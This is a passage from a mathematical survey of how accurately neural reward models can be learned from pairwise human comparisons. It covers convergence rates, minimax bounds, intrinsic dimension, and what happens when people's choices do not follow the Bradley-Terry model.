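Theorem 3.8 of Luo and colleagues gives the uniform-convergence rate, n^(−β/(2β+d)), for a squared error. They keep the width fixed and let the depth grow as n^(d/(2d+4β)), times a logarithm. The number of weights then grows in proportion to the depth, so weights times depth is of order n^(d/(2β+d)), the same capacity as in the balance above. With 100,000 comparisons, β = 2 and d = 10, the network, already a million units wide, would also be about 100,000 layers deep and have around 10^17 weights.

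Part of the gap to the fastest rate is easy to close. Luo and colleagues bound the excess expected loss of the best network by a constant times ε, but under the Bradley-Terry model this excess is at most ε²/2. Balancing ε² against the same estimation term gives an exponent of 2β/(4β+d), which is 2/9 in the example. Halving the error would then take 23 times as much data rather than 128 times as much. The rest of the gap comes from uniform convergence.

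Sun and colleagues prove a family of rates in Theorem 6, with exponent

(1 + g)β/((1 + g)β + d).

The parameter g runs from 0 to 1 and describes how rare very lopsided comparisons are. At g = 0 the exponent is β/(β+d), and at g = 1 it is 2β/(2β+d). The theorem also requires the fitted network's average loss to exceed the lowest in its class by no more than an amount that shrinks at the same rate as the bound.

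| Theorem | Main assumptions | Error measured | Exponent | β = 2, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 4.4 | Rewards from 0 to 1; a reference option in every choice; reward depends on d smooth features | Mean squared reward error | β/(β+d) | 1/6 |
| Luo and colleagues, 3.8 | Bounded rewards; a finite list of actions, linked by enough comparisons | Squared reward error, summed over actions and averaged over states | β/(2β+d) | 1/7 |
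| Sun and colleagues, 6 | Known embedding; lopsided comparisons limited by g; near-optimal training | Truncated divergence between choice probabilities | (1+g)β/((1+g)β+d) | 1/6 to 2/7 |

The d in Sun and colleagues' exponent is the dimension of one embedding, although each comparison involves two. A developer could join the two embeddings and train an ordinary classifier to predict the choice. But the classifier would have 2d inputs, so even at g = 1 the exponent would drop from 2/7 to 1/6 in the example. It also couldn't score a single response on its own. A reward model avoids both problems by scoring each response with the same network and subtracting one score from the other.

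### What g measures

The parameter comes from Bos and Schmidt-Hieber (2021), in *Convergence rates of deep ReLU networks for multiclass classification*, who call the condition a small value bound. For comparisons, it requires a constant C such that each option's chance p of being chosen satisfies

P(p ≤ t) ≤ C·t^g for all t between 0 and 1.

A small choice probability is about e^(−s), where s is the reward gap. The condition therefore requires the share of comparisons with a gap wider than s to fall at least as fast as e^(−gs). With g = 1, each extra point of gap makes such pairs at least 2.7 times rarer in the long run. With g = 0, any distribution of gaps meets the condition.

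The factor 1 + g comes from the approximation error. Bos and Schmidt-Hieber use a network to approximate the probabilities directly, to within ε. An error of ε in a probability of size t adds roughly ε²/t to the divergence, and at most about a fraction t^g of the inputs have probabilities that small. Together, these inputs add up to about ε²·t^(g−1). For g below 1, this is largest at the smallest t the network can resolve, which is about ε, so the added divergence is about ε^(1+g). At g = 1, every scale of t contributes about equally, and the total is ε² times a logarithm. Balancing ε^(1+g) against ε^(−d/β)/n gives the exponent in the theorem.

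Bounded rewards always allow g = 1. If no gap exceeds R, every choice probability is at least σ(−R) = 1/(1 + e^R), so the condition holds with C = 1 + e^R. The smoothness class that Sun and colleagues define contains only bounded rewards, so every reward in it qualifies for the exponent 2β/(2β+d) if C is large enough. For gaps of up to 10, C has to be about 22,000.

The divergence is at most ε²/2 however lopsided the choices are, so the penalty for a reward model is quadratic even without the condition. Sun and colleagues approximate the reward first, but then convert its error to an error in probability and apply the weaker general classification result. The condition matters more in Bos and Schmidt-Hieber's setting, where a class can have probability zero, which no finite score can represent.

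### From truncated divergence to reward error

Sun and colleagues bound the truncated divergence, which caps each log ratio at B. Bos and Schmidt-Hieber give an example that shows why the cap matters. Both outcomes always have probability 1/2, but the class contains a function that assigns one outcome probability 0 in part of the input space and probability 1 in another part. This function can fit a small data set perfectly by chance, so maximum likelihood may select it. Without a cap, that possibility makes the expected divergence infinite.

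When the truncation level B is at least 2, the squared Hellinger distance is at most the truncated divergence. This follows from the inequality log(p/q) ≥ 2(1 − √(q/p)), whose right-hand side never exceeds 2. Sun and colleagues state that the squared distance is at most half the truncated divergence, but this fails in the example of A and B, where the squared distance is 0.057 and half the divergence is 0.055. Correcting the bound by this factor of 2 does not affect the rate.

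If the two inputs are independent draws and both the true and fitted rewards have a range of at most R, the curvature inequality gives a mean squared reward error of at most 2.5/σ′(R) times the truncated divergence. The bound on the reward error therefore has the same exponent as the bound on the divergence. Sun and colleagues don't require the fitted rewards to be bounded, so this step requires clipping the network's output.

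### What the logarithms hide

The logarithmic factors matter at realistic sample sizes. Luo and colleagues' bound contains (log n)²·n^(−1/7) in the example with β = 2 and d = 10. This product increases until n reaches about 1.2 million, and it falls below 1 only at around 3 × 10^24 comparisons. Li and colleagues give (log n)³·n^(−1/6), which increases up to 66 million comparisons. Sun and colleagues' bound contains (log n)³·n^(−2/7) when g = 1 and the depth is the smallest their theorem allows, and this product starts to fall at about 36,000 comparisons.

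The bounds are too loose over these ranges to show an improvement, but the actual error need not rise. Developers can therefore use the exponents only as a rough guide to the value of more data.

### Why no estimator can do better

A different argument shows that n^(−2β/(2β+d)) is the minimax rate. It builds a large family of smooth rewards that differ only in small details, then shows that n comparisons are not enough to determine most of those details.

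Suppose inputs are independent and uniform on the cube. We divide the cube into h^(−d) cells of side h and, in each cell, either leave the reward at zero or add a bump. The bump is positive in one half of the cell and negative in the other, so that its average is zero and centring leaves the reward unchanged. Smoothness β limits the bump's height to about Kh^β. Let v be the mean square of the bump over its cell, so v is of order h^(2β).

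Adding the bump in one cell changes the reward by a function whose variance over the whole cube is v·h^d. The mean squared change in the reward gap is twice that, because the two inputs are independent draws. The divergence, which measures how much we can learn about the bump from the comparisons, is at most one eighth of the squared change in the gap for each comparison. It therefore averages at most v·h^d/4 for one comparison and n·v·h^d/4 for all n.

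We now choose h so that this total is 1/2, which means v·h^d = 2/n. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(KL/2), which is 1/2 here. So if the bump is equally likely to be present or absent, any method of guessing which from the record is wrong with probability at least 1/4.

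Every fitted reward implies such a guess, since within the cell it is closer either to the bump or to zero. When the guess is wrong, the mean squared error over the cell is at least v/4. Averaged over all patterns of bumps, the mean squared reward error is therefore at least v/16, and for at least one pattern it must be that large. Since v is of order h^(2β), the condition v·h^d = 2/n makes h of order n^(−1/(2β+d)). The unavoidable error is then of order

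n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

With β = 2, d = 10 and a million comparisons, there are about 19,000 cells, and each contains an input from roughly 100 comparisons. A hundred nearly random choices determine a reward only to within about 0.2, which is more than the height of the bumps, about 0.14, again ignoring constants. Choosing the pairs better would not improve the exponent, because each comparison involves at most two cells and the developer has to learn the reward in all 19,000.

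### What binary labels cost

Stone proved in 1982 that the same exponent is optimal for regression, where the data are noisy numerical values of a smooth function. The argument is almost identical. If a score has Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, changing its expected value by Δ produces a divergence of Δ²/(2s²). For a comparison, changing the reward gap by Δ produces a divergence of at most Δ²/8. By this measure, a comparison is at best as informative as a numerical reading of the reward gap with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2.

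Binary labels therefore change the constants but not the exponent. The constants can be large when reward gaps are wide. The equivalent noise level at a gap of u is 1/√σ′(u), which is 2 when u = 0, 12 when u = 5 and 148 when u = 10.

This is partly why *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) replaces squared reward error with error in pairwise win rates, which can be much smaller under the Bradley-Terry model. The paper also questions whether comparisons define a meaningful numerical reward or only an ordering. The minimax rate assumes that such a reward exists and bounds the error in its values, not just in their order.

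### A theorem that reaches the optimal rate

A closely related model attains this rate with neural networks. Luo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects*, give each of M items its own fixed score and add a smooth function of the circumstances. A tennis player's chances, for instance, could depend on a personal score plus an effect of age. They fit the scores and a ReLU network together by maximum likelihood and prove that the root-mean-square error of the network is at most of order

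n^(−β/(2β+d)) + √(M/n),

apart from a factor of (log n)². The first term looks just like the rate in Luo and colleagues' theorem on reward models, but that theorem bounds the squared error. Squaring the new bound gives n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + M/n, up to constants and logarithms, so the exponent is twice as large. In the example with β = 2 and d = 10, it rises from 1/7 to 2/7.

The two papers prescribe nearly the same widths and depths, so the improvement comes from a better analysis, not a different network. Luo, Fang and colleagues also let the weights grow to about n^(d/(2β+d)), whereas the earlier estimation bound assumed weights between −1 and 1. The covering number grows only with the logarithm of the weight limit, so allowing larger weights adds little to the error bound.

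The theorem assumes that each item's circumstances are drawn anew and independently for every comparison, with a density bounded above and away from zero. The same kind of independence lets the error in reward differences bound the error in the reward itself. The theorem also assumes bounded scores and a random comparison graph with enough edges.

The term M/n is the error from estimating a separate score for each item. It is smaller than the other term once n exceeds about M^(1+2β/d), which is around 900 comparisons for β = 2, d = 10 and M = 130 items. A reward model has no separate scores, so only the error from the smooth part matters. When Luo, Fang and colleagues raised β from 0.8 to 5.8 in simulations with two-dimensional circumstances, the errors fell at first and then levelled off, as expected once the separate scores account for most of the error.

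### Rewards with a fixed number of parameters

The rate is much faster when a developer knows the form of the reward and only has to find W coefficients. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao studied this case for linear rewards in 2023. With independent inputs and small reward gaps, a standard calculation gives the constant. The information in one comparison about the coefficients is a matrix I equal to a quarter of the average of (x − x′)(x − x′)ᵀ. After n comparisons, the errors in the coefficients have a covariance of about I⁻¹/n. The mean squared error in differences is then the trace of 4I·I⁻¹/n, which is 4W/n, and the mean squared reward error is half of that:

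mean squared reward error ≈ 2W/n.

For a linear reward on the 2,048 coordinates of *OR Else*, this is 0.51 with 8,000 comparisons, 0.041 with 100,000 and 0.004 with a million. Wider gaps increase the constant, but the error still falls as 1/n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a lower bound of order W/n, so this exponent is optimal.

In the parametric case, too, replacing numerical scores with choices changes the constant in the error rate but not the exponent of n. For a linear reward that the class can represent, Lee and colleagues prove an error bound for a fit to n scores whose leading term is of order s²W/n, where s² is the noise variance.

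*Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) analyses a fixed questionnaire rather than random pairs, and some pairs may appear much more often than others. It shows that the questionnaire's information matrix determines the smallest error that any estimator can guarantee. With enough comparisons, maximum likelihood reaches this limit up to constant and logarithmic factors. Fewer comparisons may be enough to ensure that finite best-fitting coefficients exist, but between these two sample sizes the bias can still be large enough to matter, even though it shrinks faster than the random error.

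Li and Xu also give an example in which a linear reward can be estimated even though the comparison graph is disconnected. Four options have the features (0,0), (1,1), (0,1) and (1,0), and people compare only the first with the second and the third with the fourth. If each option had its own score, these comparisons could not link the two pairs. But a linear reward uses the same coefficients for every option, so comparisons of the first pair determine w₁ + w₂ and comparisons of the second determine w₂ − w₁, up to sampling error. Together they give both coefficients and so all the reward gaps.

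A network fitted to a smooth reward behaves like a parametric model whose number of coefficients grows as comparisons are added. In the example with β = 2 and d = 10, the best number of weights is about 19,000 for a million comparisons and 100,000 for ten million. With ten times as much data, the best number of weights is about five times as large, and the error falls by only about half. With a fixed set of coefficients, the error would fall by a factor of ten, but only if the true reward has the assumed form.

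## Why can intrinsic dimension replace ambient dimension?

The rates derived so far assume that inputs can lie anywhere in a cube. With the 2,048 coordinates of *OR Else*, these rates imply that more data would bring almost no improvement. But embeddings of real text probably occupy only a small part of the cube, because their coordinates vary together. If the responses in a data set differed only in length and formality, two numbers would determine each response's embedding, and all the embeddings would lie on a curved two-dimensional surface in the 2,048-dimensional space.

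A sheet of side 1 divides into 100 patches of side 0.1, however many coordinates the surrounding space has. The cube has 10^2048 cells of that size, but nearly all of them contain no inputs, so the reward there doesn't matter. Methods that average over nearby inputs benefit from this automatically because they only use distances. Chen and colleagues cite older proofs that the error of nearest-neighbour and kernel methods depends on the intrinsic dimension. A ReLU network receives the raw coordinates, so a proof for networks must show that a fairly small network can use those coordinates to compute positions on the sheet.

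### Manifolds, charts and reach

The sheet is an example of a manifold. A set is a d-dimensional manifold if d coordinates are enough to describe the part of it around any point, so that nearby points have nearby coordinates and vice versa. Such a part, together with its coordinates, is called a chart. The number d is the manifold's intrinsic dimension, and the dimension D of the surrounding space is the ambient dimension.

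A sphere is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. Chen and colleagues cover it with six charts, each a hemisphere described by two of the three original coordinates. Near the rim of a hemisphere, a step towards the rim hardly changes those two coordinates, so a reward that is smooth on the sphere can be very steep as a function of them. Smaller charts avoid this.

The maximum chart size depends on the reach ρ, the largest distance such that every point closer than ρ to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, because its centre is equally far from every point on it. A rolled-up sheet whose layers are 0.2 apart has a reach of at most 0.1, because a point midway between two layers is equally near to both. A manifold with a large reach therefore has no sharp bends and no layers that nearly touch.

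Charts with a radius below ρ/2 are nearly flat. On the circle, the points within 0.5 of the top form an arc that extends 29 degrees to each side. Projecting this arc straight onto the tangent line at the top shortens distances along it by at most 12.5%. Seven such arcs cover the circle. Projecting the whole circle onto that tangent line would put the top and bottom points in the same place.

A reward has smoothness β on a manifold if it has smoothness β in the local coordinates of every chart. This condition doesn't limit how much the reward changes between two nearby sheets of the manifold. In the earlier arithmetic example, a right and a wrong answer had embeddings 0.01 apart and rewards 5 points apart. If right answers lay on one sheet and wrong answers on another, the reward could be smooth on each, but the manifold's reach would be at most 0.005.

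### Building the network chart by chart

Chen and colleagues first cover the manifold with C balls of radius just under ρ/2. The part of the manifold inside each ball is one chart. A linear layer then computes an input's local coordinates by subtracting the ball's centre, projecting the result onto the tangent plane at that point, and shifting and rescaling the coordinates to fit in the cube [0,1]^d.

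The next step splits the reward into C pieces. Each piece is the reward multiplied by a smooth bump that is zero outside its chart, and the bumps add up to 1 everywhere on the manifold. In the d local coordinates, each piece is a smooth function on a cube, so the Taylor polynomials described earlier approximate it to within ε with about ε^(−d/β) weights.

The linear layer also produces local coordinates for inputs outside the chart. In the chart at the top of the circle, the bottom point has local coordinate 0, the same as the top point. Without a correction, the network would add the top point's reward to its output for the bottom point. To prevent this, a separate part of the network computes the squared distance from the input to the ball's centre by adding up D squares. It then converts this distance into a switch that is 1 well inside the ball and 0 outside it. The network multiplies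 each piece by its switch and adds up the results.

A ReLU network is continuous, so the switch has to fall from 1 to 0 across a thin shell just inside the edge of the ball, where it can be off by almost 1. This adds little error because each piece of the reward vanishes at the edge of its chart and is therefore small throughout the shell.

Computing the switch from distances keeps D out of the exponent. Schmidt-Hieber's 2019 proof also uses charts, but its network computes the bumps as functions of all D coordinates. According to Chen and colleagues, that proof requires the bumps and the coordinate maps to have about βD/d derivatives, which is about 410 for β = 2, d = 10 and D = 2,048. With that much smoothness, a function of D variables needs ε^(−D/(βD/d)) = ε^(−d/β) weights, which gives the right exponent but only under a very strong assumption.

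### Where the ambient dimension enters

The table shows how many weights each part of the network needs, up to constants. The last two columns use C = 1, β = 2, d = 10 and D = 2,048.

| Part of the network | Order of the number of weights | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances and switches | C·D·log(D/ε) | 20,000 | 22,000 |
| Local coordinates | C·D·d | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Taylor polynomials | C·ε^(−d/β)·log(1/ε) | 230,000 | 9.6 million |

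Only the part of the network that computes the Taylor polynomials grows much larger as ε shrinks, and it works in d coordinates. The parts that handle all D coordinates only compute distances and linear projections, so their size is proportional to D. All the weights stay below a fixed limit, so the earlier bound on the covering number applies to this class of networks.

The likelihood proof never refers to the dimension of the inputs. It uses only the approximation error and the covering number, so it works on a manifold without any change. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the mean squared reward error is at most of order

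ε² + (ε^(−d/β) + D)/n,

and choosing the best ε gives

n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + D/n.

Chen and colleagues prove a bound with the first term, multiplied by (log n)³, for noisy numerical observations of a smooth function. Their theorem omits the D/n term, which is negligible for fixed D once n is large enough. Li and colleagues keep a similar term in their bound for policy evaluation, where n is the number of recorded state transitions.

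For current data sets, the D/n term can be the larger one. With β = 2, d = 10 and D = 2,048, the D/n term is 0.26 at the 8,000 comparisons of *OR Else*, and the other term is 0.08. The two are equal at about 43,000 comparisons. At a million, the D/n term is 0.002 and the other is 0.019. A developer with a small data set might therefore gain more from an embedding with fewer coordinates than these exponents suggest.

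Developers don't have to find the charts. Maximum likelihood searches the whole network class, and the proof only requires that one network in the class has this structure. The fitted network may work entirely differently.

Knowing the manifold in advance would not improve the exponent. The proof of the earlier lower bound used small bumps in the cells of a cube, and the same argument works with bumps on the h^(−d) patches of the manifold.

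### What a small reach costs

If the reach halves while the area stays the same, the radius of the balls must also halve, and the number of charts grows by a factor of about 2^d, or about 1,024 for d = 10.

The proof gives a much larger factor. It adds up the errors of all C charts, so each piece must be accurate to within ε/(3C), and the total number of weights is of order C·(3C/ε)^(d/β). For β = 2 and d = 10, this number grows as C⁶, so halving the reach multiplies it by about 10^18. Most of this growth is avoidable because the switches are exactly zero outside their charts, so only the few charts that contain an input contribute to the error at that input. If the proof counted only those charts and rescaled each piece to fill its cube, the factor would be about 1,024.

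Even then, the constants can be enormous. If right and wrong answers lie on ten-dimensional sheets 0.01 apart, the reach is at most 0.005, and the number of charts is at least 200^10, or about 10^23, times what it would be with a reach of 1. Measuring smoothness along the sheets removes the large constant K from the reward, but the small gap between the sheets now makes the number of charts large. This number can greatly overstate the difficulty, though, since a network could tell two flat, parallel sheets apart with a single steep switch.

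### Inputs near a manifold

Real embeddings are unlikely to lie exactly on a manifold. Suppose instead that every input is within a distance a of one, where a is smaller than the reach, so each input has a single nearest point on the manifold. Chen and colleagues mention 2020 work by Cloninger and Klock, who assume that the reward depends only on this nearest point. Small variations away from the manifold then don't affect the reward.

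If the reward changes away from the manifold with a slope of at most K, moving an input to its nearest point on the manifold changes its reward by at most Ka. Ignoring these variations adds at most about K²a² to the mean squared reward error. For K = 1 and a = 0.01, that is 0.0001. With β = 2 and d = 10, the main error term would take about 10^14 comparisons to fall that low. With K = 500, as in the arithmetic example, the bound would be 25, too large to be useful.

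A network could also learn how the reward varies away from the manifold, but this brings the problem closer to the full D-dimensional one. In 2019, Shen, Yang and Zhang proved an approximation bound for functions on a neighbourhood of a manifold. According to Chen and colleagues, the dimension in the bound's exponent lies strictly between d and D, and the bound does not improve with smoothness above 1.

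### Sets too rough for charts

Charts based on tangent planes need a smooth manifold. *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Nakada and Imaizumi, 2019) instead uses the Minkowski dimension, which only requires counting boxes. A set has Minkowski dimension d if covering it with boxes of side h takes about h^(−d) boxes as h shrinks. The Koch curve, a fractal with corners at every scale, has no tangent lines to project onto, but its boxes can still be counted. It needs four times as many whenever their side shrinks to a third, so its dimension is log 4/log 3, or about 1.26.

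The network approximates the reward only in boxes that contain possible inputs. In each of these, it uses a Taylor polynomial in all D coordinates and makes the approximation fall to zero just outside the box. Neighbouring boxes would interfere if the network added up all the approximations. The proof instead sorts the boxes into groups whose members are well separated, adds up the approximations within each group, and takes the largest of the group totals. The number of groups depends only on D, so the depth can stay fixed as ε shrinks.

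The network needs about ε^(−d/β) weights, for any d above the Minkowski dimension. For regression, Nakada and Imaizumi obtain the error rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors, and prove that it is optimal. They point out that earlier guarantees for kernel methods require smooth manifolds or similarly regular data. Kernel methods might also work well on rougher sets, though, since this compares only what people have proved.

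This generality has two drawbacks. The reward must be smooth throughout the D-dimensional cube, so separating right and wrong answers into different sheets no longer helps. The constant in the number of weights also contains a factor of D^d. Nakada and Imaizumi describe the constants as polynomial in D, which is true for fixed d, but with D = 2,048 and d = 10 this factor is about 10^33. It arises because the smoothness condition limits each partial derivative separately. A step that changes all D coordinates can therefore change the reward much more than a step along one coordinate, so the boxes have to be smaller.

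There are only finitely many texts of a given maximum length, and a finite set has Minkowski dimension zero because the number of boxes needed to cover it stops growing once the boxes are small enough. The theorem would then allow any d above zero, but the constant would be extremely large for small d. The relevant dimension describes how the number of boxes grows at the scales that the data can resolve. With β = 2, d = 10 and a million comparisons, the best cells have a side of about 0.37, again ignoring constants. An intrinsic dimension measured between very close neighbours could therefore be the wrong one to use in the rate.

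### Rewards that depend on a few features

The reward can also be simple when the inputs are not. Suppose people care only about accuracy and politeness. Li and colleagues express this idea in their Assumption 4.3, which writes the reward as

r(x) = f(ψ₁(x), …, ψ_m(x)),

where the m features ψ and the function f all have smoothness β. The features are unknown, and the network has to learn them from the comparisons. In the exponent of their Theorem 4.4, β/(β+m), the number of features is the only dimension, and the dimension d of the input space does not appear.

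This can't be true in general. Suppose the reward is the only feature and f leaves it unchanged. Then every reward of smoothness β satisfies the assumption with m = 1. For β = 2, the theorem would give an exponent of 2/3, but the minimax exponent for d = 10 is 2/7. The theorem contradicts the lower bound whenever d is larger than 2m. The reference option in their data doesn't resolve the conflict, because the information in each choice is still at most proportional to the squared change in the rewards.

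The mistake is in the last step of the proof, which builds one network for f and one for each feature and gives each of them about ε^(−m/β) weights. That is enough for f, which has m inputs. But the features are functions on the d-dimensional input space, so each needs about ε^(−d/β) weights in the worst case. The total is therefore

ε^(−m/β) + m·ε^(−d/β),

and the second term dominates whenever the features reduce the dimension.

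The same step assumes that the network for f doesn't amplify errors in the features. A network can follow f closely and still amplify them, because it can zigzag steeply around f. The proof can avoid this by using the slope of f itself, which is bounded when β is at least 1. Feature errors of ε then change the reward by at most a constant times ε. With the correct size for the feature networks, the exponent becomes β/(β+d), or 2β/(2β+d) with the quadratic penalty.

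Schmidt-Hieber's theory of composed functions accounts for this correctly. Each stage has its own rate, which depends on the smoothness of its functions and the number of variables each one takes, and the slowest stage determines the overall rate. If f has smoothness below 1, the theory also reduces the effective smoothness of the features, because f then magnifies small errors in them.

The table applies this accounting to two features on a ten-dimensional input space, where f has smoothness 2.

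| What the features are like | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Known before the comparisons | 2/3 | 2.8 times |
| Smoothness 10, all ten coordinates | 2/3 | 2.8 times |
| Smoothness 2, three coordinates each | 4/7 | 3.4 times |
| Smoothness 2, all ten coordinates | 2/7 | 11 times |

Unknown features therefore help only if they are easier to learn than a general reward of smoothness β. Linear features are also easy to learn. Two linear features of 2,048 coordinates have 4,096 coefficients, which add an error of order 4,096/n.

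Li and colleagues use their theorem to explain why a small preference data set can be enough to fine-tune a large model. The explanation works if pretraining has supplied the features, because the comparisons then only have to determine f. If the pretrained features are off by δ and f has a slope of at most K, this can increase the mean squared reward error by as much as about K²δ², unless further training on the comparisons corrects the features.

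In practice, pretraining supplies thousands of coordinates rather than two labelled features, and the rate of Sun and colleagues depends on how many there are. If the embeddings lie on a low-dimensional manifold, the chart construction allows the manifold's intrinsic dimension to replace the number of coordinates in the rate. Pretraining then makes the reward smooth in the embedding coordinates, and the manifold's low dimension keeps the exponent large.

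### Why comparing two inputs does not double the dimension

A reward model works in d dimensions because it scores each input separately and then subtracts one score from the other, whereas a classifier that takes both inputs of a comparison at once works in 2d dimensions.

The covering number makes this precise. If f is within δ/2 of g at every input, then f(x) − f(x′) is within δ of g(x) − g(x′) for every pair. A cover of the rewards with radius δ/2 therefore gives a cover of the differences with radius δ and no more members. The logarithm of the covering number is of order δ^(−d/β) for these differences and δ^(−2d/β) for arbitrary smooth functions of pairs. With β = 2, d = 10 and δ = 0.1, these orders are 100,000 and 10 billion.

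Sun and colleagues emphasise that their model is antisymmetric: swapping the two inputs reverses the sign of the predicted difference. But antisymmetry alone would not lower the dimension. Suppose we divide the inputs into 100 cells and treat everything within a cell as equal. A general function of pairs then has 10,000 values to learn, and an antisymmetric function still has 4,950, one for each pair of different cells. A reward model has 99, because one of the 100 rewards can be set arbitrarily.

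The saving comes from the subtraction. Two separate networks, one for each position in the pair, would need only twice as many weights as a single network, and the dimension in the exponent would still be d. Using the same network for both inputs removes this factor of two and makes the prediction antisymmetric.

A pair classifier has fewer dimensions when both responses answer the same prompt, because the prompt's coordinates appear only once. If prompts have 4 dimensions and responses have 6, the classifier works in 16 dimensions and the reward model in 10. For β = 2, the exponent is 1/5 for the classifier and 2/7 for the reward model.

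The subtraction also prevents a reward model from representing circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A), which a pair classifier can learn. The reward gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, so a model that scores A above B and B above C must also score A above C.

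## What is learned when people do not follow the choice model?

A reward model can only predict choice probabilities of the form σ(r(x) − r(x′)). People's choice probabilities may not have this form for any r, a problem called choice-model misspecification. Enlarging the network doesn't fix this, as it would if the network class were merely too small. The rates measured how far the fitted reward is from the true reward behind the choices, so they need a different target when no such reward exists.

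### The closest reward

Let p be the real probability that people prefer x to x′. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood still selects the reward function r° whose predicted probabilities have the smallest average divergence from p. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves this for comparisons from any source. The average weights each pair by how often annotators compared it, so r° depends on the choice of pairs as well as on people's preferences.

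At the minimum, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to each option's reward is zero. For one comparison, the derivative is the predicted probability that the option is chosen minus the real one, so these differences must sum to zero over all the comparisons that involve the option. This balance condition means that r° predicts the right total number of wins for every option, even if it is wrong about every pair.

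Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly if the winning and losing responses to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability as a winner to its probability as a loser. They suggest that strong dependence between winners and losers is a warning sign, for example when someone produces the winner by editing the loser. But dependence alone doesn't show that the model is wrong, because the winner and loser are generally dependent even when a developer draws two responses at random and a person picks one exactly as the model predicts.

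### Two groups with different strengths of preference

Suppose half the annotators see a large difference between A and B and none between B and C, while the other half see no difference between A and B and a large one between B and C. Each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and annotators compare all three pairs equally often.

| Pair | Gap in group 1 | Gap in group 2 | Average gap | Pooled choice probability | Fitted gap |
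|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.741 | 1.32 |
| B over C | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.741 | 1.32 |
| A over C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.982 | 2.64 |

No reward explains the pooled choices. A probability of 0.741 corresponds to a gap of 1.05, so the gaps from A to B and from B to C should put A 2.10 above C, but the direct comparisons of A and C imply a gap of 4. The fitted reward is a compromise that predicts 0.789 for A over B, 0.789 for B over C and 0.933 for A over C. It matches neither group's reward nor the average of the two.

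The compromise depends on which pairs annotators compare. The fitted gap between B and C is 1.05 if they compare only A with B and B with C, but 2.95 if they compare only A with B and A with C. The people and their preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more comparisons of the same pairs would not bring the two estimates closer.

### Ranking by win rate

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is choosing or by what criterion. It proves that if every pair is equally common and the model can give each option any score, the fitted rewards rank options by their average win rate against all the others, as a voting rule called the Borda count does. This follows from the balance condition, which makes each option's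 predicted average win rate equal its real one. An option with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate against the same opponents, so its real average win rate is higher too.

The Borda count can rank an option first even when most people prefer another. In one of their examples, 60% of people value A at 10, B at 3 and C at 2, another 30% value them at 0, 3 and 2, and the remaining 10% value them at 0, 1 and 2. Each person picks whichever option they value more. A has the highest average value and beats both B and C with probability 0.6. But B beats C with probability 0.9, so B's average win rate is 65% against 60% for A, and the fitted reward of B is about 0.15 higher. A would come first if annotators compared A with B more than 1.5 times as often as each of the other pairs.

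Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can, in general, recover the average values or even their order. Suppose everyone values A at 0, and B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest. B then wins half the time, and its average value is 1. If B were worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, it would still win half the time, but its average value would be −1. Noise in people's choices doesn't remove the problem. If 32% of annotators prefer B by 5, 68% prefer A by 1, and all follow the Bradley-Terry model, the pooled choices are again even, although B's average value is 0.9 higher. Swapping A and B leaves the pooled choices even but makes A's average value 0.9 higher.

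Hidden context also matters in real reward models. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models on a public set of chatbot comparisons in which some labels reflected helpfulness and others harmlessness. Because the prompts originally revealed which criterion applied, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They tested the models on 187 pairs of chatbot responses, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to get around safety training. The model trained on both criteria scored the harmful response higher in 25% of the pairs, compared with 4% for a model trained on harmlessness alone and 52% for one trained on helpfulness alone.

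Their remedy is to fit a distribution of rewards to each response, so that disagreement widens the distribution. One version of this method scored the harmful response higher in 32% of the pairs, more often than the ordinary model trained on both criteria did. Scoring responses by a low quantile of the fitted distribution reduced this to 13%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66% with or without the low quantile, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

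### Cycles

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. No scalar reward can fit these preferences, because each one requires a reward gap of log 2, about 0.69, and the gaps around a cycle must sum to zero. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, each option wins half its comparisons, so the balance condition gives all three the same reward. This flat reward predicts a probability of 1/2 for every pair. Its average divergence from the true choice probabilities is 0.057, the lowest any scalar reward can achieve.

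The flat reward also depends on which pairs annotators compare. If they never compare C with A, the fitted reward matches the other two pairs perfectly and puts A 1.39 above C. It predicts that people choose A over C 80% of the time, when they actually do so 33% of the time, and this error can't be detected from the recorded comparisons.

Adding a cycle to choices that otherwise follow the Bradley-Terry model doesn't change the target reward r°, as long as the cycle adds as many wins as losses for each option. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with small networks on simulated data. With 131,072 comparisons, the root-mean-square distance to the target reward was 0.10 without cycles and 0.07 with them. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities rose from 0.028 to 0.066 with cycles. The learned reward approached the same target either way, but it could not predict the cyclic part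 of the choices.

### Richer representations can expose cycles

A reward model computes rewards only from the embeddings of responses. If two responses have the same embedding, they must get the same reward, and the model cannot detect a conflict between them. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study what happens as an embedding separates more responses.

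Let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs with the same two embeddings as the pair in question. For any reward f computed from the embedding, they prove that the excess loss over perfect knowledge of p splits exactly into two parts:

E[KL(p, σ(f(x) − f(x′)))] = E[KL(p, p̃)] + E[KL(p̃, σ(f(x) − f(x′)))].

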